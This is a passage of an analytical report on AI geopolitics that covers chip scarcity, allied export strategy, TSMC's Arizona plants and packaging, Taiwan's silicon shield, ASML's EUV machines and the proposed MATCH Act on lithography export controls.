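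Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Its first practical project is a system for checking and speeding up valuable AI cargo, starting in Panama. The State Department invited bids in August, offering up to $50 million, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people have protested against a planned technology hub in the Philippines, roughly the size of 3,000 football fields. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), China's state-run science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an exclusive small circle that is blockading the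 AI supply chain.

One year is a short time for an initiative involving mines and factories, so the lack of visible output is only weak evidence against the idea. But it does mean that the coalition's real work still happens outside the initiative, through companies' contracts and export rules that Washington negotiates with one government at a time.

### Do exports to allies cost the frontier chips?

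In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, based its case for the coalition on the shortage of chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that chip supply has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on AI growth. TSMC's chief executive put demand at about three times what the company could produce, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Chipmakers are also wary of building too many factories. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and past slumps had already reduced the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 to three. CNAS argues that because output is roughly fixed for now, every chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for American and allied companies.

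A decision by Nvidia in March 2026 supports the argument. When uncertainty about the rules held up sales to China of the H200, an older accelerator, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. TSMC makes the H200's dies on 4 nm lines and Vera Rubin's on 3 nm lines, but both products need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. American rules require exporters to certify that H200 sales to China don't take capacity away from the American market, but CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify this.

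The same reasoning ought to apply to chips exported to Japan or Germany. CNAS replies that most exported chips go into data centres that American companies build abroad, and that those companies still decide how to use the chips. Without foreign sites, the companies might also run short of places with enough electricity.

Whether this reply works depends on how many accelerators the United States can power. Suppose that Nvidia makes 100 accelerators and exports 20 to allied countries, where American companies run 14 of them. American companies then have 94 accelerators, 80 at home and 14 abroad, which is six fewer than if all 100 had stayed home. But if the United States has only enough power to run 85, keeping all 100 at home would leave 15 idle, while exporting 20 lets American companies run 94. In this example, exports give American AI companies more usable accelerators if the country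 can power fewer than 94 at home, and fewer if it can power more.

The location of a chip therefore matters less than who runs it. The other six accelerators in the example go to foreign companies or to governments that want sovereign AI, AI capability they control themselves. American developers lose those six just as they would if Nvidia had sold them to China, but the chips don't strengthen a rival. Supporters of the coalition view see this as a loss, though perhaps an acceptable one if it keeps the allies that supply the memory and machines, while supporters of the adoption view see getting chips to foreign users as the goal.

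### Winning as market share

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, proposed market share as the measure of who is winning. He argued in 2025 that the United States will have won if the world is using American chips and models in five years, and lost if it is using Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models.

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, follows from this idea. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a whole package, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and the government supports them with diplomacy and finance. Rhodium, writing a year later, reports no completed sale under the programme. It finds that Chinese companies have won almost none of the AI cloud market abroad, but attributes this to causes other than the programme. China is short of chips, and Huawei's plans to export small numbers of accelerators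 to the Gulf and South-East Asia fell through under the threat of an American backlash. CNAS adds that the programme needs a good supply of chips to export, so it competes with the frontier laboratories for them as long as chips are scarce.

Supporters expect foreign users to strengthen the leader in four ways. Revenue is the most obvious, since foreign customers help pay for the next generation of models.

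The argument about standards has the best historical evidence. CNAS warns against repeating what happened with 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. By its account, the United States pioneered the technology but Huawei built the networks. Rhodium traces this to a protected home market. Beijing reportedly made Chinese operators reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment purchases, and more than 90% of their 5G purchases, for Huawei and ZTE. The two companies have taken about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018. Brazil, India and several European countries have signalled that they will follow China's choice of radio frequencies for future networks.

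It is less clear that habit will keep AI users with one country's products. Programmers who have learned Nvidia's software are slow to leave it, but people can change models in an afternoon. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending routine work to cheap Chinese models. Rhodium concludes that lock-in is hard to achieve with models, and CNAS doubts that chips alone create it. If they are right, market share today is a poor predictor of market share in five years. These doubts also undermine the argument for selling chips to China to keep it dependent, especially as Beijing is spending billions to replace them.

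Political alignment is the fourth benefit. The United States has made some trade deals conditional on the other country following American export controls, which in practice discourages purchases from Huawei. This has worked so far, but mostly because Huawei has little to sell. Rhodium expects the pressure to weaken once China can offer AI infrastructure at scale.

Which country leads by Sacks's measure also depends on what one counts. In 2025, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and American models made up 31%. Among the 20 most popular AI apps in June 2026, American products had about 1.4 billion monthly users and Chinese products about 1.3 billion. In software that businesses rent online, 37 American companies earned over $1 billion each in 2024, and no Chinese company did. Free downloads bring in very little money, so a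 country could lead in downloads and still struggle to pay for its next model.

### Spread at home and spread abroad

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best historical argument for putting adoption ahead of invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he finds that the countries that gained most from three industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools or electricity, through their whole economies. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain because ordinary American factories adopted new machinery more widely. Ding attributes this decades-long process to education and institutions that trained large numbers of average engineers, not just a few brilliant ones.

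Ding's argument is mainly about the spread of technology within the leader's own economy, though people often cite it in support of technology exports. A country could follow his advice completely and have no foreign users. His work is therefore a better objection to the frontier-first strategy than to self-reliance. China's government has drawn a similar lesson, and aims for AI to reach more than 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Rhodium finds these targets vague and thinks a shortage of compute will make them harder to meet. A supporter of the frontier-first strategy could answer that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, while sufficiently capable AI might do the engineering itself.

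### Eight layers

In Rhodium's study, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues tried to measure the whole contest, from minerals to apps. They scored three players from 0 to 4 on each of eight layers, mainly using market shares. Their "G7+" consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
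|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (mobile networks, cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On its own, the United States leads China in three of eight layers, though only narrowly in semiconductors. With its partners, it leads in four and is level in AI models. Adding up the columns gives crude totals of 10.5 for the United States, 13.9 for China, and 17.2 for the United States and its partners together. Rhodium concludes that only a coalition can match China's scale.

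The semiconductor score averages equipment, materials and manufacturing, so it leaves out American strength in chip design. The score for models puts China slightly ahead because it includes adoption, although American developers have built every model that advanced the frontier since 2023. And the sum gives a smartphone factory the same weight as a chip factory. Someone who cares only about reaching transformative AI first would ignore devices and mobile networks but would still need semiconductors, where the partners contribute more than three quarters of the combined score. The table supports the coalition view on almost any weighting, but it supports the adoption view only if the lower-tech layers turn out to matter.

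Rhodium thinks they will, because it expects much of AI's value to come from robots, vehicles and factories. It describes two possible worlds in 2035, as choices rather than predictions. In the good one, the United States and its partners buy from each other, specialise, and respond together when China restricts exports. In the bad one, Washington assumes that partners will always give up control in return for access to American technology. The partners instead build expensive national systems and fill the gaps with Chinese components. Chinese companies win most of the contracts for the next mobile networks in poorer countries, and sell their own devices and AI services through those networks. Export controls weaken as partners tire of them, and by 2035 China has its own equivalent of EUV lithography.

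According to the adoption view, a leader that dropped its partners would be harmed gradually. It might keep the best model for years while other countries bought less and less from it, and the loss would show first in sales and standards. The coalition view predicts faster damage, since a break with a foundry affects customers within months. In Rhodium's bad scenario, the loss of foreign users eventually leads to this faster damage too, because countries that no longer use American technology have little reason to protect it.

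Which foreign ties matter most depends largely on how soon transformative AI arrives. Rhodium itself says that AI that speeds up its own development could make America's advantage in compute more valuable. If that happened in 2028, contracts for mobile networks in the 2030s would matter much less, but the supply of chips before then would matter even more.

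## Chipmaking in Taiwan and the attempt to move it to the United States

Chips are the foreign input an AI leader needs most, and American governments have tried hard to bring their production home. By December 2026, one TSMC plant in Arizona was making advanced chips in volume, and several more were under construction. If the rest of the supply chain can move to the United States within a few years, the country will depend on Taiwan only temporarily. Otherwise, a frontier-first strategy will depend on the island, which China claims as its own, until well into the 2030s.

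### Why TSMC is hard to copy

Any chipmaker can buy most of the machines in a TSMC factory, and Intel and Samsung own many of the same models. TSMC's advantage lies largely in its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. An advanced wafer goes through more than 1,000 steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one wafer in 1,000, only 37% would survive (0.999^1000). Cutting the losses to one in 10,000 would raise that to 90%. Engineers reduce these losses by tracing faults to individual steps, which takes long practice on the same kind of production line.

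Most of the people with that practice live in Taiwan. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 87% of TSMC's 83,000 employees work there and that the company has set up 57 semiconductor programmes at 17 Taiwanese universities. Suppliers are also close, and Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, says the company can get anything it needs within an hour.

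Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no factories in Arizona, and American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones. In Taiwan, TSMC runs its own gas systems, but in Arizona it hired the industrial gas company Linde. A fault at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the plant and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The plant's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

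Another reason the newest production stays in Taiwan is that the research is done there. Chip companies prefer to start a new process near the laboratory that developed it, because the developers are best placed to fix the faults that appear in early production. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC had 10,000 people working on 1 nm chips in 2025, and that the company said its American plans would not affect its work in Taiwan. A plant abroad normally gets a process after Taiwanese engineers have made it reliable.

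TSMC had already tried making chips in the United States at WaferTech, which it founded in Washington state in 1996. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, later said he had been "extremely naive" to expect costs like those in Taiwan. The plant took four years to run smoothly, and even then its profit margin was 20% to 25% lower than in Taiwan on identical products. Chang later called the American drive to make more chips at home "a very expensive exercise in futility".

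The Arizona plant has done better than he predicted. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's Arizona business said early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. But Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the 4 nm process in Taiwan, and that most of the early Arizona chips were small, around 100 square millimetres, while an Nvidia die is close to 800.

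A standard formula shows how much size matters. If faults fall at random on the wafer, the yield is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of faults per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI's estimate of 60% for an 800 mm² die implies about 0.064 faults per square centimetre. At that rate, 94% of 100 mm² dies would work. If a worse factory had twice as many faults, its yield on the small dies would fall only to 88%, but its yield on the large ones would fall to 36%. Good results with phone chips are therefore weak evidence that a plant can make accelerators. Arizona now makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B200, and the City of Phoenix describes the plant's yields as comparable to Taiwan's. If that holds for the Blackwell dies as well, TSMC has shown that it can transfer a mature process across the Pacific.

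### Arizona's output in December 2026

三立新聞網's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026) summarises an early December New York Times article on the state of the project. The figures come from Handel Jones, who runs the research firm International Business Strategies. The Arizona plant makes about 30,000 wafers a month at 4 nm, while Taiwan makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month, including 2 nm and 3 nm ones. Jones calls the plant a major achievement but estimates that it provides only 10% to 12% of TSMC's supply. That range matches Arizona's output divided by Taiwan's, whereas Arizona's share of their combined output is 9% to 11%.

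The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* gives a much lower figure, putting the plant at 24,000 wafers a month and 2.3% of the world's advanced output in 2026. This implies a world total of about a million wafers a month, so its definition of "advanced" must include many older processes. Jones's comparison is more useful for AI.

TSMC is building the Arizona site in stages:

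| Arizona plant | Process | Status in late 2026 | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Operating | Late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Built, equipment going in | By third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm | Under construction | About 2029 |
| Fourth | Not announced | Early construction | About 2030 |
| Fifth | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December | About 2030 |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction | 2028, according to a January report |

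TSMC has moved up the start of production at its second Arizona plant, originally planned for 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that American customers had pressed for the earlier date. But Taiwan should be making 1.6 nm chips by then, so Arizona will still be about two generations behind.

Taiwan's government requires overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind those at home. In 2025 The Economist's *Why Trump's MAGA AI ambitions will be still tied to Taiwan* reported that the government had relaxed its restrictions, perhaps to appease President Trump. TSMC's Arizona site is two generations behind, which is further than the rule requires, so the rule isn't what holds it back at present. Building time and TSMC's habit of starting new processes in Taiwan are enough to explain the gap. The rule could matter later, because TSMC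 plans to begin volume production with its next big process, A14, in 2028, and Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, reports that the Arizona site will eventually use it too.

TSMC's Arizona plant is two generations behind the company's newest process but currently only one behind what Nvidia needs. Phone makers usually adopt the newest process first, and AI accelerators follow. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips use 3 nm lines even though TSMC already makes 2 nm chips.

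The gap in volume will also take a long time to close. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the October earnings call that the company would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. TSMC told investors in 2025 that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below. If it does, most of the newest chips will still come from Taiwan even when the site is complete.

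### $265 billion or $365 billion?

At the groundbreaking for the fifth plant on 4 December 2026, Wei said TSMC was investing another $100 billion. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026) describes how Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the total as $265 billion, then corrected himself after Trump leaned over and whispered "365". Several outlets then reported $100 billion of new investment.

TSMC had not committed any new money. It told Reuters that its official investment "remains US$265 billion" and that Wei had already mentioned the $100 billion in July (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). When Reuters asked about the difference, a White House official repeated the higher total. But the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), dated 16 July, supports TSMC's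 figure, adding $100 billion to an earlier $165 billion.

TSMC's $265 billion pledge is a plan with no fixed end date. The company expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment worldwide in 2026, so the pledge equals more than four years of its total capital spending at that rate. Most of the money will have to be spent in the 2030s.

### Packaging still happens in Taiwan

A processor die made in the United States must still be packaged before it can be used for AI. In TSMC's CoWoS process, manufacturers first make an interposer, a thin layer carrying very fine wiring. They bond the processor dies and HBM stacks to it side by side, with thousands of short connections between them. They then mount this assembly on a larger base, which connects it to the circuit board, and test it.

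Larger packages are harder to make, partly because they bend as they heat and cool, which can break connections. A lithography machine can print only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, and accelerator makers want to join far more silicon than that. TSMC now mass-produces packages the size of five exposures, roughly 4,300 square millimetres, and is developing packages the size of 9 and 14 exposures. Wei thinks no other company can yet make the five-exposure size in volume.

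Nvidia names Amkor and SPIL as partners for packaging in the United States. But *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) found that every Blackwell die made in Arizona was still going to Taiwan for packaging in July, and the New York Times reported in December that Arizona's chips were still being sent there. Flying dies across the Pacific costs little, since they are small and valuable. However, a halt to packaging in Taiwan would stop American-made accelerators too. It would also affect customers sooner than a halt at the foundry, because packaging comes only about eight weeks before an accelerator ships.

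TSMC had begun early work on its first American packaging plant by April 2026, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) says the first two such plants will reportedly open in 2028. That is possible but optimistic, because the first would open between spring 2028 and spring 2030 if the plants take the two to four years that CNAS gives for a new chip factory.

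Amkor, an American packaging company, may be ready at about the same time. It broke ground in October 2025 on a $7 billion campus in Peoria, near Phoenix, and planned to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. A year before the groundbreaking, TSMC had agreed to use Amkor's Peoria site for CoWoS work. So accelerator dies made in Arizona will probably still go to Taiwan for packaging throughout 2027, and companies will spend the first year of packaging in the United States learning the process.

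### The case for onshoring

Supporters of onshoring, which means moving production into the country that uses the product, first argue that it is dangerous to make nearly all advanced chips in one place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips and that losing them would be "an economic apocalypse". According to a New York Times investigation reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, his percentage is slightly too high, but officials had repeatedly warned the technology industry about this risk. Companies had little reason to act on their own, because a firm that bought American chips would pay more every year, while its competitors would share most of the benefit in a crisis.

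Governments have tried to change that calculation with money and threats. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants, and the Biden administration promised TSMC up to $6.6 billion in 2024, when the company raised its Arizona plan from $40 billion to $65 billion. The administration expected this to put Arizona on course to make about a fifth of the world's most advanced chips by 2030, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has estimated that such investments could give the United States at least 28% of advanced chipmaking capacity.

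The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. Lutnick said in January 2026 that he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and that companies that didn't build there might face a 100% tariff. That month the United States and Taiwan agreed to a trade deal that provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the supply chain.

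The deal also tied tariff relief to construction. While a Taiwanese company builds an American plant, it may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the special chip tariff. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company that used its whole allowance would then make one chip in America for every 1.5 it imported, or 40% of the total (1 ÷ (1 + 1.5)), which matches Lutnick's target.

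Officials credit these policies with TSMC's growth in Arizona. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and TSMC attributed the March 2025 expansion to customer demand. Patel and colleagues reply that the "customers" for overseas plants are really foreign governments. Both explanations are probably partly true. TSMC first chose Arizona at Washington's urging, but its orders are about three times what it can make, so it now has a commercial reason to build wherever it can find land, power and staff.

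The same shortage weakens the tariff as a threat. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that TSMC has become more open about its bargaining power. If Nvidia has no other chipmaker to turn to, it will pay much of the tariff itself. Trump says Taiwan "took" the American chip industry, which makes a tariff sound like a way of getting it back. An American scholar disagreed, telling Focus Taiwan that the two countries are partners (*Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals*, 2026). On that view, the tariff falls on American designers who chose to have their chips made in Taiwan.

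Cost is the usual objection to onshoring, but it matters less for accelerators than for most chips. Heritage says the Arizona plant charges more than comparable plants in Taiwan. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025) argues that common estimates of the American premium are too high, since so many companies have plants in the United States. If the premium were 50%, using American dies in a B200 would add $450 to the roughly $900 cost of its two dies, raising the chip's $6,400 production cost by 7%. The increase would be at most 1.5% of the selling price. Chang's warning that American plants would be uncompetitive is more serious for cheap chips with thin margins.

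### Intel and Samsung

TSMC's move brings production under American jurisdiction, but a Taiwanese company still owns the plants and knows how to run them. TSMC is looking at sites in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but Wei insists that TSMC operate any plant it shares. Intel is the alternative for a government that wants an American owner. Samsung is also foreign, but using it would at least reduce reliance on Taiwan.

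Both were struggling when Arizona's first yields came out. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Intel, which was due to receive the largest CHIPS Act award, was delaying projects and considering asset sales. In August 2025 the government converted much of Intel's grant money into a stake of nearly 10% in the company, and in September Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. Late that year, Intel started volume production in Arizona on its 18A process, which roughly rivals TSMC's 2 nm. Its finance chief said that yields were high enough to meet demand but too low for good profits, and might not reach normal industry levels until 2027.

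Intel made those first 18A chips for its own laptops. Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to use the process, but Nvidia invested in Intel without promising to move production of its accelerators there. Intel also packages advanced chips in New Mexico. This may be its most useful contribution to national self-reliance, because a customer could have TSMC make dies in Arizona and Intel package them without sending them abroad.

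In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract, running until 2033, for Samsung to make Tesla's AI chips at its plant in Taylor, Texas. South Korean press reports in late 2025 put the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process at 50% to 60%, apparently for phone chips. If those chips measured about 100 mm², the earlier formula gives a yield below 2% for an 800 mm² die. Real results would be better, since designers build in spare circuits and a year of work has probably improved the process. But the calculation helps explain why Nvidia pays TSMC's prices and waits in its queue.

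### How much could Arizona supply in 2028?

Although Arizona accounts for a small share of TSMC's supply, its 30,000 wafers a month would have come close to meeting the entire 2025 demand of four big AI chip companies, if the plant had made nothing else. Epoch AI found that these companies used about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies that year. Based on Jones's figures, Arizona and Taiwan together make 280,000 to 330,000 advanced wafers a month, and 12% of that is roughly 36,000.

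An estimate for 2028 needs some assumptions:

- The number of wafers needed for accelerators grows by half each year from 36,000 a month, and reaches about 122,000.
- American buyers take 75% of them, or 91,000, which was the American share of the world's AI compute in April 2025.
- The first Arizona plant still makes 30,000 wafers a month, and the second averages 20,000 in its first full year.
- Half of this output goes to accelerators.
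- American packaging lines handle a quarter of those accelerator dies, or the dies from about 6,250 wafers a month.

The assumption that only half goes to accelerators allows for the plant's other customers. Apple's executive chair, Tim Cook, said on 4 December that the number of Apple chips made there would pass 100 million by the end of the year. At 100 square millimetres each, those chips would need about 166,000 wafers, which is nearly half the plant's annual output if they were all made in 2026.

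| Growth in wafers needed | US demand, wafers a month | Dies from Arizona, half for accelerators | Dies from Arizona, all for accelerators | Also packaged in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 91,000 | 27% | 55% | 7% |
| 100% a year | 216,000 | 12% | 23% | 3% |

On these assumptions, Arizona could supply between an eighth and a quarter of the dies that American buyers want in 2028. In an emergency, the government could double that share by ordering the Arizona plants to make only accelerators. The number of accelerators finished in the United States would stay the same, because packaging capacity would limit it. Intel's packaging lines could raise that number if Nvidia had adapted its designs to them in advance.

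The growth rate is the most important assumption and also the weakest. If AI progress continues to depend on more compute, demand may well double each year, and Arizona would fall behind even while it expanded. The estimate also treats all wafers as equal. Arizona will have no 2 nm production in 2028, so a company that wants the newest accelerators may still need Taiwan for the dies. These accelerators also all need HBM, most of which comes from South Korea.

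### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip industry, which they call the silicon shield, protects them because the United States and its allies depend on it too much to risk losing it to a Chinese invasion. According to The Economist, this is why Taiwan used to require TSMC to keep its most advanced production at home. Patel and colleagues report that both the government and the public worry that sending the technology abroad could weaken the island's sovereignty.

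The argument that onshoring weakens the shield is that a president has one less reason to risk war with China over Taiwan if American companies can get enough chips from Arizona. Trump's complaints about Taiwan add to this worry, because a president who sees the island mainly as a competitor may not defend it for other reasons.

But American support for Taiwan is older than the chip industry there. In 1979, eight years before Chang founded TSMC, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to help the island defend itself. In 1996, when TSMC was still fairly small, President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area after China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan. Even if Taiwan made no chips, its position close to Japan and the Philippines would matter just as much, as would the doubts its loss would create among American allies. Some Taiwanese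 also see the Arizona plants as a way to bind the two countries together. Lai has described the plants as part of a "non-red" supply chain that excludes China.

In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours fewer American military commitments, warns that the shield could trap the United States. If the United States must fight for its chip supply, it is less free to decide whether to fight, and a war over Taiwan would probably stop the factories it was meant to save. People who share this concern see a weaker shield as a benefit of onshoring. They and those who regret a weaker shield both expect American dependence to fall, but they disagree about whether the United States should be free to stay out of a war.

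The Arizona plants have so far done little to reduce US dependence on Taiwan. In 2028 the United States will probably still get most of its accelerator dies, and nearly all of its packaging, from Taiwan. The Arizona plants will also still need Taiwanese engineers and processes. Taiwan's government may have more to fear from the research centre that TSMC plans to build in Arizona than from the additional factories. The factories have to wait for each new process to arrive from Taiwan, but a large enough research centre could one day develop its own.

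## Lithography machines from the Netherlands

TSMC's plants in Arizona need the same EUV lithography machines as its plants in Taiwan, so moving chipmaking to the United States doesn't reduce dependence on ASML, the only company that sells them. The Netherlands' power over the United States seems limited, however, because ASML can't build the machines without American and German parts, and the US government has repeatedly persuaded or pushed the Dutch government to limit what the company sells to China. In December 2026 the two governments were arguing over a bill that would greatly tighten those limits.

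### How an EUV machine prints a chip

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light:

W = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on how well the factory controls the process. Take k as 0.3. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm with an NA of 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nm wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and with an NA of 0.33 it gives lines of about 12 nm. ASML's newest model, known as High-NA, raises the NA to 0.55 and gets down to about 7 nm. (Names such as "4 nm" for a process generation no longer correspond to any measured width.)

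A factory with only DUV machines can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time, but this costs more and ruins more chips.

No ordinary lamp or laser gives off enough light at 13.5 nm, so the machine has to make its own:

1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber at a rate of 50,000 a second.
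2. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma so hot that it gives off EUV light.
3. A curved mirror collects the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the whole path is in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses.
4. The light bounces off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and more mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size.
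5. The image falls on a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, while a moving stage positions the wafer to within a few nanometres.

Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of EUV light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7^10). The source therefore has to be extremely powerful, and the mirrors have to be almost perfectly smooth. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre.

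### Why nobody else sells one

Nikon and Canon of Japan once led the lithography market, but neither brought an EUV machine to market. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV only around 2019. The company spent more than €6 billion on development. In 2012 its biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, shared the risk by buying ASML shares and promising about €1.4 billion for its research. A newcomer would need similarly patient investors, as well as chipmakers willing to put an unproven machine into a working factory. Chinese engineers are trying to build an EUV machine, backed by a government that cares less about profit.

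ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 for €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each, and a High-NA machine costs well over €300 million. At the end of 2025, its order backlog for all products, which it now publishes only once a year, was €38.8 billion, more than its total sales that year of €32.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, sales reached a record €11.7 billion, and net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

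### American and German parts

The tin-droplet light source comes from Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML bought in 2013. Trumpf, a German family firm, makes the laser that hits the droplets. Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors, and ASML owns almost a quarter of the division responsible. ASML has no second source for any of these parts. Much of the early EUV research was American. In the 1990s, US national laboratories worked on it with money from Intel and other chip companies, and ASML got access to the results.

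The American government could therefore stop ASML from finishing new EUV machines by forbidding Cymer to export. But TSMC, Samsung and Intel would then get no new machines. This would hurt American AI companies long before it hurt China, which gets no EUV machines anyway. A Dutch ban on exports to American allies would be just as self-destructive. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) points out that ASML, Europe's largest technology company, sells almost nothing in Europe.

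The United States also has a more limited but more usable means of pressure in its export law. American rules can cover a machine built abroad if enough of its value is American. The usual threshold for exports to China is 25%, but in October 2023 the United States lowered it to zero for certain DUV machines going to advanced Chinese chip factories, unless the exporting country had its own controls on them. A separate rule, the foreign direct product rule, can cover goods made with American technology even if they contain no American parts. These rules let the United States block a sale to one customer without affecting the rest of ASML's production. ASML has good reason to comply because it has factories, staff and important customers in the United States. The Dutch government cannot put comparable pressure on American AI companies without harming ASML.

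### How soon a cut-off would affect chip production

If ASML stopped delivering machines, the ones already installed would keep working. ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, and a year's deliveries are about a sixth of that total. Losing a year's deliveries would slow the growth of chip production but would not reduce production. The slowdown would still hurt a country whose AI strategy depends on having more compute each year.

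Losing ASML's servicing would do more damage. In an EUV machine, tin gradually dirties the collecting mirror, and droplet generators wear out. Engineers must clean or replace these parts, recalibrate the optics and install new software, and ASML keeps its own staff at customers' factories for this work. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their DUV machines, though it gives no source for the estimate. EUV machines need more upkeep, so they would probably deteriorate faster. A chipmaker with plenty of spare parts and experienced technicians could delay this, perhaps by months.

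Losing ASML would therefore affect the supply of accelerators more slowly than losing TSMC, which customers would notice after about four months. A government would have some time to negotiate, but not nearly enough to develop a replacement.

### The MATCH Act

The dispute between Washington and The Hague is about DUV machines. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but Chinese chipmakers have learned to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, with repeated DUV exposures. They bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, IO+ reports, and more than 300 are thought to be running in China. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, considers DUV lithography the easiest place to control China's AI supply chain.

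Republican and Democratic members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in both houses on 2 April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking tools 150 days to match American restrictions. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), the restrictions would cover sales of immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine, which print through a thin layer of water. ASML would also have to stop maintaining the machines it has already sold to Chinese chipmakers.

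If an allied government did not comply, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's machines, on the grounds that they contain American technology, software or components. Sources differ on whether this step would be optional. IO+ says the US export control agency could take it, while Stanciuc (2026), citing the bill's Senate sponsors in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, says the Commerce Department would have to. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to enforce the law. President Trump might then choose not to enforce the harshest parts, but a later president could enforce them.

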